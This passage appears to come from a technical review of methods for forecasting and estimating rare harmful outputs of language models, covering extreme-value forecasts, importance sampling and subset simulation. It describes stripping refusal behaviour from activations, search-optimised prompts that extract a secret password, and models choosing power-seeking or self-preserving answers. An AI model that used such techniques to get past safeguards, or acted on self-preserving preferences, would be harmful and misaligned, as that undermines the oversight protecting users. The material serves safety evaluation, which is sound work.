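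Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose failure probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Its forecast is 1/n, where n is the value at which Q(n) equals the threshold. In the example, one query in 2.4 billion would fail more than half the time with the original inputs, compared with one in 2.1 million with the changed input.

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one output. The method simulates many queries. It takes the top 1/m of their failure probabilities from the line and the rest from the evaluation sample. If the line in the example described every query, the average aggregate risk for 100,000 queries would be about 12% with the original inputs and 77% with the changed input.

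Changing one measurement by a factor of ten raises the worst-query risk about elevenfold, the behaviour frequency more than a thousandfold and the aggregate risk about sixfold. Behaviour frequency is so sensitive because it depends on where the line crosses a distant threshold, and a small change in the slope moves that point a long way.

### How the forecasts performed

For the main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model without the usual refusal training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to give harmful information in reply. Sampling would have taken far too much compute for probabilities this low, so in most tests they chose one harmful sentence per topic, or a key word in it, and calculated its probability directly from the model's probabilities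 for each word. As Angell and colleagues point out, this is only a proxy, since a model can give the same information in many other wordings.

The researchers divided the queries into evaluation samples of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

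| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The errors were very uneven. 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with samples of 100 to 1.3 with samples of 1,000. The log-normal baseline barely improved with larger samples, because its fit still depends mostly on ordinary queries.

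The Gumbel-tail method also underestimated the worst-query risk less often than the baseline did, in 34% of cases against 72%. The baseline assumes a normal distribution, which has a lighter tail than an exponential one, so it tends to underestimate the risk from rare queries. For behaviour frequency, these moderate underestimates become enormous, as the example above suggests.

Much of the remaining error came from chance variation between evaluation samples. When the researchers averaged the forecasts of behaviour frequency over many samples, the error fell from 0.8 to 0.4 orders of magnitude. A developer with a single sample can't average forecasts this way.

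A smaller test used sampled outputs, which is closer to what most testers can do. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries per topic, or 500 outputs where failures were very rare. They counted an output as a failure if it contained the key word anywhere, and kept only topics where no query in a first batch of 100 failed more than half the time. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure rate among 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

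The forecasts' average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. (The paper gives the absolute error as 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in an appendix.) Using the highest rate in the evaluation sample as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. When the highest rate was below 50% in the evaluation sample but above 50% in the deployment set, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times out of four.

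These errors are not comparable with the 1.7 in the main test, because the failure rates were much higher, which left less room for error in orders of magnitude, and the forecasts extrapolated less far. Sampling noise also inflated the highest observed rates in both the evaluation samples and the deployment sets, so the test shows that the method can forecast the highest observed rate, but not that it can forecast the highest true probability. With 100 outputs per query, most queries with failure probabilities well below 1% produce no failures, so they have no usable score.

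The method also worked on ordinary, non-adversarial instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers measured how likely it was under each prompt to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. These errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28 when no prompt in the evaluation sample had made the model favour the misaligned answer, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The two methods had similar errors when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score. The model's choice between two written options may also be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

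Forecasts can also guide a search for failures. Given a fixed budget, a tester might generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The fit uses ten scores, so it is sensitive to the particular sample, which may also be too small to reach the true tail. The method doesn't estimate its own uncertainty. The tests assumed that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but attackers adapt. The deployment sets were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation samples. They suggest that forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on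 a logarithmic plot. That understates the problem, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice the longest distance in the tests.

### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where such forecasts go wrong. On the scale of the elicitation score, they split the error as

forecast − actual highest score = rank noise + curvature − effect of missing kinds of query + remainder.

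The remainder is small for some tails, such as the exponential, but can be as large as the rank noise for power laws and for scores with an upper limit.

| Source of error | When it arises | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rank noise | Always | Too high or too low by chance, usually too high on average |
| Curvature | The tail is lighter than exponential | Too high |
| Curvature | The tail is heavier than exponential | Too low |
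| Missing kinds of query | A rare, risky kind appears only in deployment | Too low |

Rank noise arises because the true rarity of the top scores is unknown. On a logarithmic scale, those scores are rarer, on average, than the method assumes. The fitted line therefore tends to rise too quickly, and its forecasts become more excessive the further it is extended. Let one unit be the increase in score when queries become 2.7 times rarer. With ten scores, the average excess is 0.8 units when the deployment is ten times the size of the evaluation sample, 1.5 units at 100 times and 2.3 units at 1,000 times. At 100 times, the average forecast for an exponential tail equals the expected worst score in a deployment with 4.6 times as many queries.

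This would explain why only 34% of the misuse forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too low, and why their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. A tester can remove the average overestimate by assigning the top scores slightly different survival probabilities, or by reading the line at a slightly less extreme point, but the random part of the error remains.

Curvature error arises when the scores don't follow the assumed straight line. The line overestimates scores that rise more and more slowly as queries get rarer, and underestimates scores that rise faster and faster. Using more than ten scores reduces the rank noise but can increase the curvature error, because the line must then fit a longer stretch of the tail.

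The effect of missing kinds of query is the most worrying for safety because it can't be detected from the sample. If one query in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail half the time, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly contain several. The line fitted to that sample then describes only ordinary queries, and fitting it better would not help.

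### Eleven models on toxic prompts

To test the method on real prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 English prompts labeled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word, and they could calculate the probability of this exactly. They tested six Qwen3 and five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, with 44 prompts in each evaluation sample.

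The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the actual highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with a median of 28 across the models. The factor showed no trend with model size. Among the Gemma models, it was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

This result is limited because it takes each model at its worst deployment size and uses a very small sample of 44 prompts. The same kind of score gave different results for Qwen3-0.6B with larger samples. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. For other quantities, such as response length and a toxicity rating, the forecasts were mostly too high, probably because those scores approach a ceiling and the line does not level off.

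So the direction of the error depends on the behaviour and the sample size, and the 34% from the misuse tests is not a general property of the method. The results may differ because a single model wrote all the misuse queries on a given topic from the same instructions, while thousands of users wrote the WildChat prompts. A more varied population contains more kinds of rare query, which a small sample can miss.

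### Training a model to fail predictably

No forecasting method can detect a kind of query that is missing from its sample, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune the model so that a straight line fitted to its highest scores on a small sample predicts its highest scores on a large one.

At each training step, they split a set of queries at random into a small evaluation sample and a large stand-in for deployment, fit the line to the first and measure its errors on the second. The training loss is

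sum over the highest deployment scores of w · (forecast score − actual score)²,

where the weights w make each order of magnitude of deployment size count equally. The model's parameters then change in the direction that reduces this loss. A model could also make the forecast accurate by becoming more dangerous, for example by raising the risk of ordinary queries until the line reaches the worst ones. In the main version, each score therefore influences training only when its influence would lower that score. A penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

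The main language-model test was a game in which the system prompt gives Qwen3-0.6B a secret password and tells it never to reveal it. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text that a search program had optimised to extract the password. An evaluation sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while the matching deployment set of 891 almost always contains at least one. Before training, the average squared error was 3.1, so a typical forecast was off by 1.8 orders of magnitude. After training, the squared error was 0.07 on passwords not used in training, a typical error of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

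Forecastability training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, as did direct safety training. With a risk that low, it hardly matters whether the forecast is off by one order of magnitude or two. The more relevant results come from a version of forecastability training designed to leave the model almost unchanged. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2, or the typical error by a factor of about 1.8, and improved forecasts on 33 of 40 held-out sets.

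The advantage over ordinary training also depended on the task. In a simulated grid where an agent must avoid rare traps, forecastability training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training to improve the agent's performance reduced it by a factor of 15. With a further correction to the forecasts, the reduction was a factor of 52 for forecastability training and 26 for ordinary training.

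Training against a measurement can spoil the measurement. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum removed the safeguard against raising scores from an early version of the training. The forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%.

In the other, early training runs on the toxic prompts seemed to succeed at every model size, with the probability of an offensive first word falling by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude. But in a check at three of the four sizes, none of 16 ordinary prompts got a usable reply, and most replies consisted of asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour missed this collapse because it compared the models at a different point in the response from the one where the risk score was measured.

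The remedy is to check the trained model with measurements that played no part in training. The password score covers only the first word of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password after that. To test this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model, Qwen3-4B. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those it did so only after the first word. The trained model leaked it in none. By the rule of three, its leak rate on these prompts could still be as high as about 0.04%, or higher if the replies are correlated.

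A harder problem is that the training sets must already contain the rare kinds of query. The researchers tested new passwords and new prompts, but only of kinds that had appeared in training. A developer who already has examples of a dangerous kind of query can measure it without extrapolating. The training is therefore most useful to someone who needs many forecasts from small samples of a known population, and it offers little protection against a trick nobody has thought of. The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters.

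### Attaching an interval

A forecast without an interval hides how little ten scores can establish. If the tail of the elicitation score is exactly exponential, a tester can calculate one. Let z be the tenth-highest score in the evaluation sample, and h the average amount by which the nine higher scores exceed it. The ratio

T = (highest deployment score − z) / h

then has a distribution that depends only on the number of scores used and, for large samples, on how many times larger the deployment is. The tester can find its range by simulation. Draw an evaluation sample and a deployment set from any exponential distribution, calculate T, and repeat this many thousands of times. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the sample, T lies between about 3.9 and 17 in 95% of cases.

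In the worked example, z is −2.63 and h is 0.176. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, the highest score lies between about −1.9 and 0.4, so the interval for the worst-query risk runs from 0.09% to 50%, around a forecast of 1.7%. For a billion queries, the interval is about 7% to 98%. The tester would learn that some query will probably fail fairly often, but not whether it will fail one time in 15 or nearly every time.

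A better fit can narrow this only somewhat. For 44 evaluation queries and a deployment of 891, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that the usual fit has a mean squared rank noise of 10.4 in the units above. No forecast that shifts and scales with the ten highest scores can bring it below 5.1. More evaluation queries help because they shorten the extrapolation and let the tester fit more than ten scores without leaving the tail.

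This interval accounts only for rank noise, not for curvature, missing kinds of query, or errors in the failure probabilities. The tester has to compare forecasts with outcomes to learn about those.

### Backtesting on held-out queries

A backtest holds out part of the data and checks forecasts against it. With 10,000 measured queries, one can draw 100 at random, forecast the highest score among the other 9,900 and compare the forecast with the actual value. The second-highest score tests the forecast for a deployment about half that size, the third-highest for one about a third that size, and so on. Repeating this with new random draws shows how much the forecast depends on the evaluation sample.

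Nearly all repeated draws from the same data compare the forecast with the same outcome, because the riskiest of the 10,000 queries is among the 9,900 in 99% of draws. Separate populations give more independent tests. Suppose a tester has backtested the method on 19 comparable topics and now forecasts a twentieth. If nothing distinguishes the new topic from the others in advance, there is a 5% chance that its forecast will be too low by more than the largest shortfall among the first 19. Adding that largest shortfall to the new forecast gives an upper limit with 95% confidence, without assuming an exponential tail.

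Such a limit is valid only for forecasts like those in the backtest. A backtest that forecasts from 100 queries to 10,000 tests the line between the one-in-100 and the one-in-10,000 query. A forecast from 10,000 queries to a million extrapolates by the same factor of 100, but into a part of the tail that the backtest never reached. The rank noise will be about the same there, but the curvature may differ and new kinds of query may appear.

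A tester can check how much missing kinds of query matter by holding out whole groups instead of random queries. Schwarzer and Niekum did this in the password game by fitting the line only to the mildest family of prompts and checking it on the other four. The average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8, which means a typical forecast was off by 3.7 orders of magnitude instead of 1.8, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Leaving out each known group in turn gives a rough idea of how far a forecast could fall short if one more group of similar severity is unknown.

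As with the Hill estimator, it also helps to vary the number of scores in the fit, for example from 5 to 50. If the forecast steadily rises or falls as the number grows, the tail is probably curved.

Backtesting can continue after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among the queries received so far and refitting the line as more arrive. Each new forecast then extrapolates less far and reflects the queries that users send. This requires measuring failure probabilities on live traffic, which takes a lot of compute if each query must be sampled many times.

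## Simulating rare failures and reweighting them

Forecasts of the worst query start from the failure probabilities of individual queries, which can be very small. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million outputs from the model under test. A tester who can alter the model, or control which queries it receives, can often use far fewer through importance sampling. This means drawing from a distribution in which failures are common, then weighting each failure by how much rarer it is under the original distribution.

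### Weighting by relative likelihood

Take a single query. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model writes output y, and Q(y) the probability that an altered, less safe version writes it. Let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. The query failure probability is

p = sum over all y of P(y) · h(y) = sum over all y of Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · h(y).

The second sum is an average over the altered model's outputs. The tester can therefore draw N outputs from the altered model and calculate

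estimate of p = (1/N) · [w(y₁)h(y₁) + … + w(y_N)h(y_N)], with weights w(y) = P(y)/Q(y).

If the altered model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The tester can calculate this weight exactly for language models, because they assign a probability to each successive word fragment, and the product of these is the probability of the whole output. The tester runs both models over the same text and divides the original model's product by the altered model's.

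In an idealised case, the original model fails once in 10,000 outputs and the altered model fails in 20% of outputs. Every failing output is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Among 500 altered outputs, the tester expects 100 failures, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 8.9. The estimate is about 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of 9%. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million outputs for the same precision, 2,500 times as many.

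### Failures that the altered model misses

Suppose the original model has two equally common kinds of failure, each with probability 1 in 20,000, and the altered model produces only one of them. The altered model still fails in 20% of its outputs, but each failure is now 4,000 times as likely as in the original model and has a weight of 1/4,000. The estimate is 0.5 per 10,000, half the true value. Its relative error, calculated from the sample, is again 9%, so the 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.59 per 10,000. Drawing 50,000 outputs would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be about half the true value.

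Language models usually give every text at least a tiny probability, so in theory the estimate is still correct on average. Suppose the second kind of failure turns up once in ten million altered outputs, which gives it a weight of 500. Out of 20,000 tests with 500 outputs each, about 19,999 will miss it and give half the true failure probability, and one will give an estimate of about 1. The average over all the tests is correct, but a tester normally runs only one.

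A tester who changes the failure criterion may need new samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tuned an altered model to write stories that scored at least 5 on a toxicity measure. The estimate from its outputs was within 3% of the estimate from a large plain sample. When they lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same outputs, the estimate was 1.2 per 10,000, while the plain sample gave 2.9. The altered model had rarely written the milder stories that now counted as failures.

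A common safeguard is to draw some of the sample from the original model. If 10% of the outputs come from it, no weight can exceed 10. But this does little to find failures that the altered model misses. In the example with two kinds of failure, only 50 of the 500 outputs would come from the original model, and the chance that they include the missing kind would be 0.25%.

A separate plain test can show that the weighted estimate is far too low, but not that it is too high. If the estimate is one in a million and 30,000 plain outputs contain two failures, the estimate is almost certainly too low, because a correct estimate would make the chance of two or more failures less than 1 in 2,000. A test of this size is far too small to detect an error of a factor of two.

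### Uneven weights

Even an altered model that covers every kind of failure may cover some much better than others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error of the estimate into two parts:

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of altered outputs that fail, and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. In the idealised case, r is 0.2 and D is 0, giving the relative error of 9%. If D were 99, the relative error would be 100%, and the method would need only 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same error, instead of 2,500 times fewer.

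D easily becomes large because an output's weight is a product over all its word fragments. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% at each of 100 fragments, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 14,000.

The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted failures would be as informative as the ones observed:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

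Suppose a sample contains 100 failures, 99 with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 100. The effective sample size is 199²/10,099, or about 4, because a single output supplies about half of the estimate.

Although a low effective sample size is a clear warning, a high one provides little reassurance. When the altered model misses half of the failures completely, all the observed weights are equal and the effective sample size is 100, the best possible value. Yang and colleagues therefore say that observed weights cannot guarantee coverage of failures that never appeared.

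### Rare outputs to a fixed query

If a failure is rare because the model rarely produces it in response to a given query, the tester alters the model. If it is rare because few queries trigger it, the tester alters the mix of queries.

Angell and colleagues steer the model by changing its internal activations while it writes. They compare the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, take the difference as the direction associated with refusing, and partly remove it. They can also mix in the original model's probabilities at each step, or let the original model take over after a certain number of word fragments. After the original model takes over, both models give each fragment the same probability, so the rest of the text doesn't affect the weight.

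The best possible altered model would write nothing but failures, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal p, and a single output would give the exact answer. Building this model requires knowing p, so Angell and colleagues approximate it by the cross-entropy method. They draw outputs under many random settings, weight the failures back to the original model, and choose the settting that maximises

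sum over the failures of w(y) · log Q(y).

This favours an altered model that often produces the original model's most likely failures. A single setting was chosen using a tenth of the 313 harmful requests, then used for all of them.

The estimates mostly agreed with those from plain sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. Angell and colleagues give the example of estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. They tested flattery and invented facts on 20 harmless queries each and found similar reductions, with the greatest advantage where the behaviour was rarest.

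With a 20-fold reduction in the number of outputs needed, 500 outputs give as precise an estimate as 10,000 plain ones. If the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 plain outputs would contain one failure on average and give a relative error of about 100%, so the estimate in this example can only indicate the order of magnitude. The true reduction could be larger, but a reference of 10,000 plain outputs per query is too noisy to show it. One of the main comparisons also left out queries whose plain outputs contained no failure (26% of queries for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B), which are the queries where importance sampling would be most useful.

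Liu and colleagues tested the same estimator on three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 outputs per estimate. The average of five estimates was off by 31%, 44% and 129%. The reference probabilities were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, high enough that plain sampling with the same budget would typically have been off by only about 9%, 7% and 28%. But in the first category, the altered model failed in 2.3% of its outputs, no more often than the original. The test is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to find a good altered model on a small budget than of how well the method works at its best.

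#### Sensitivity to wording

Because the estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could measure many more queries. They had another language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without using tricks to get round the safety training. For one request, about encouraging hostility towards foreigners, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite.

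Choosing the worst of 25 rewrites exaggerates the effect, partly through the winner's curse, but new outputs sampled from the unaltered models rule out luck as the main explanation. With 100 outputs per request, 11% of 100 original requests produced at least one harmful answer from Llama, compared with 61% of their worst rewrites. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. Very low estimates are more suspect, because an estimate will also be very low if the altered model misses the most natural way to fail.

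#### A forecast for unseen queries

The rewrites also served to test a forecast. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites as an evaluation set to forecast the risk on the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate at different thresholds.

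This is an easier task than forecasting for a real deployment, because both sets contained rewrites of the same 309 requests. Nearly every "unseen" query was therefore a new wording of a request already in the evaluation set. The formula also cannot extrapolate. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, it gives a risk of zero no matter how many queries arrive, whereas the Gumbel-tail method extends the tail beyond the highest observed value. Importance sampling could supply the failure probabilities to which the Gumbel-tail method fits its line.

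#### Other ways to reach rare outputs

Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. Their method starts many outputs, pauses them after a few word fragments, and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies those that seem likelier to fail and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. If one unfinished output with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is useless, and it remains valid if the failure criterion later changes.

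However, the reduction in sampling was modest. For toxic stories with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, one of the best groupings needed about half as many outputs as plain sampling, while grouping at random needed over five times as many. In the tests on Llama, the method's estimates were off by 14% to 26%, which was better than the steered model's but probably no better than plain sampling's.

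Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from physics. They choose a score φ(y) and sample from a distribution proportional to

e^(b · φ(y)) · P(y),

where b controls how strongly it favours high scores. A Markov chain, a sequence in which each text is a modification of the last, produces the samples. At each step, the program cuts the current text at a random point and the model writes a new ending. The program then accepts or rejects the new text by a rule that gives every text the right frequency in the long run. Combining chains with different values of b and reweighting their texts gives the distribution of scores for the original model.

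Dorman and colleagues tried this on a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories, always starting from the same words about a rhinoceros. One score was a readability index that estimates how old a reader needs to be. Using about 400 million tokens, the chains reached texts orders of magnitude rarer than any in a plain sample of the same size. Some of the extreme texts were a single syllable repeated dozens of times, which would be easy to filter out. Running the chains for twice as long changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, so the researchers think these estimates are probably accurate only to an order of magnitude.

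The method needs a score that rises gradually as outputs get closer to failure. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no failure would need a smooth substitute, and no one had shown that it works for harmful answers in their tests. Yang and colleagues tried the method on events whose probabilities they could verify, and it found no instances of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

Yang and colleagues instead train the altered model, using a guiding score to push its weights towards failures and a penalty to keep it close to the original. The guiding score doesn't have to match the failure criterion. If the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the score could reward any deletion command, and applying the exact criterion afterwards would remove the false alarms. Leaving some kinds of failure out of the score does more harm than including false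 alarms, because the altered model will then miss those failures too.

For events with probabilities from one in ten million to one in a billion, this method took on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, including the training. With 128 outputs per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95% of repeated estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The test events depended on whether particular word fragments were present, which made their probabilities verifiable but also made a guiding score easy to write. A score for deception or sabotage would be much harder to write.

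### Rare queries

When few queries cause failures, the tester can send the risky queries more often without changing the model. The tester then weights each failure on a query x by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the query's frequency in the population and Q(x) is its frequency in the test. This requires knowing the population frequencies.

Kim and colleagues used school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers, where every combination of values is equally likely. As their earlier counts showed, a single value often accounts for most of a model's failures. Their version of the cross-entropy method learns such values in ten rounds:

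1. Draw a batch of problems, at first with all values equally likely.
2. Collect the problems the model gets wrong and weight each by P(x)/Q(x).
3. For each blank, make the values that occur in the weighted failures more likely.
4. Repeat with the new probabilities.

After the last round, they mix in 10% to 50% of the original distribution and calculate the weighted estimate.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem when the answer was a majority vote over 16 outputs. On the same problem with a vote over four outputs, failures clustered less and there was almost no saving. Most of the other savings were between 1-fold and 17-fold. Kim and colleagues also report the saving for the best combination of sample sizes, but a tester wouldn't know that combination in advance.

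A simple example shows why the reduction in runs is usually small. Suppose a blank has 50 equally likely values, and one of them causes 80% of the failures, with the other failures spread evenly across the remaining 49. Even the best choice of Q reduces the number of runs only about threefold, because the scattered failures still take many runs to measure. If that one value causes 98% of the failures, the reduction is about 13-fold.

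The method also needs failures to learn from, so a batch without any leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kim and colleagues reported results only for problems with enough observed failures, and their precise estimates are mostly for failure rates of 0.01% or more. The failure rate of 0.001% that "five nines" in their title refers to is still largely a goal. At the rates they could measure, the method distinguished between models that look equally good on ordinary benchmarks. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b-low failed in 0.025% of cases and Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 0.061%.

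Real user queries have no blanks to fill in, and their frequencies are unknown. A developer could sort logged conversations into groups, oversample the risky groups and weight each failure by its group's share of the traffic. But the estimate would still miss any risky kind of query that doesn't appear in the logs.

### Subset simulation

A tester who can't find any failures to start from can approach them in stages. Subset simulation writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If severity has to pass the levels b₁ < b₂ < b₃ before reaching the failure threshold τ, then

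P(severity ≥ τ) = P(≥ b₁) · P(≥ b₂, given ≥ b₁) · P(≥ b₃, given ≥ b₂) · P(≥ τ, given ≥ b₃).

If the factors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their product is 0.0003. Plain sampling needs about 3,300 outputs to see one such failure, but a few hundred outputs are enough to estimate each factor.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a program built on this principle. One behaviour it measures is runaway length, where severity is the number of tokens in the response. RareTrap sends 1,000 prompts and sets the first level so that the longest 10% of responses reach it. It then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts that produced those responses, and keeps a changed prompt only if its response still reaches the level. After 900 such attempts, it sets the next level in the same way.

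For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 fragments, and about a third of the last set reached the threshold of 20,000. The estimate was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000, from 3,700 runs. If all the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need about 100,000 runs to match that. The real error is larger because each set of prompts descends from only 100 prompts in the previous set.

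Each further factor of ten in rarity takes only 900 more runs, but the method needs intermediate cases that lead from mild ones to severe ones. Suppose one peculiar prompt makes a model write forever, while similar prompts get short answers. Nothing in the earlier levels would lead towards that prompt, so the estimate would leave it out. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four cases, and RareTrap's averages over five runs agreed with the plain sampling results. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons.

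#### An artificial population of prompts

RareTrap's probabilities are for prompts that no user would send. The program draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" language model represents word fragments, and takes the fragment nearest to each point. The resulting string of 40 fragments need not make sense. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of such prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

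Changing the surrogate changes the population of prompts, which can change the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron-Nano-9B reached 20,000 fragments on 54.5% of prompts built from its own representations, but on only 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Both figures can be right because they are rates over different populations. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment.

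A fixed surrogate does allow comparisons between models. On the prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the probability of a runaway response ranged from 0.4% for Qwen3-14B to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. But the size of a difference between models may change with other prompts. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to produce repetitive text with one surrogate and seven times as likely with another.

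### Extrapolating from inside the model

Some methods estimate a failure probability without producing any failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an early comparison of estimation methods, used small models with one, two or four layers and random inputs from known distributions. The rare event was that a particular token was the model's most likely next token, with probabilities from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000.

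Their importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that produce the target fragment. Their extrapolation methods instead recorded the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for each possible next fragment. The simplest fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit, then calculated how often that gap would shrink to zero.

Suppose the gap averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. Zero is then five standard deviations below the mean, and a normal distribution puts the probability of a gap below zero at about 3 in ten million. If the standard deviation were 4.4, the probability would be nearly ten times as high. So a small error in the fit, or a tail slightly heavier than the normal distribution's, can change the answer by a factor of ten.

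Both approaches beat plain sampling in these tests, and importance sampling tended to beat extrapolation. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because it could work in cases where search fails. For example, a model might misbehave only when a cryptographic hash of its input, a number that changes unpredictably with any change to the input, takes a certain value. A search can't get gradually closer to such an input, but someone who understands the mechanism could calculate how often one occurs. Wu and Hilton also think extrapolation could suggest new ways to make rare outputs rarer, whereas importance sampling essentially amounts to training on the failures it finds.

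*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) combines the two lines of work. It estimates the probability of a rare event by applying a staged approach, like that of subset simulation, to the internal activations of trained models.

#### A path of altered models

A proposal from May 2026 extrapolates through a series of altered models. At each step of writing, it mixes the logits of the original model with those of a version that has lost its tendency to refuse:

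α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (altered logits).

The model is fully altered at α = 0 and is the original at α = 1. The tester measures the failure rate at values of α where failures are common, plots the logarithm of the rate against α, fits a straight line, and extends it to α = 1. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line gives 0.1% at α = 0.9 and about 0.03% for the original model.

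Goodfire, an AI research company, had earlier amplified the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning, which made harmful responses 10 to 300 times more common. This helps developers notice a rare behaviour, but doesn't tell them how rare it is without the amplification.

The first test of the path method used Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests that had drawn no harmful answers from the model in 100 outputs. The task was to identify which requests produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 outputs. The path method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it did better than importance sampling. However, the test measured how well each method ranked the requests, not how accurate its estimates were. Estimates that were all ten times too high would have ranked the requests equally well. The importance sampling also drew directly from the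 fully altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found so important.

The straight line is an unproven empirical pattern, and it may not hold if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the original model fails in one way once in 100,000 outputs and in another way once in a million, and the altered model fails only in the second way. The line will reflect only the second kind of failure, so the estimate will be about ten times too low. Importance sampling would underestimate the rate for the same reason.

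### Access, cost and typical errors

| Method | Access needed | Cost in published tests | Main assumption | Errors observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
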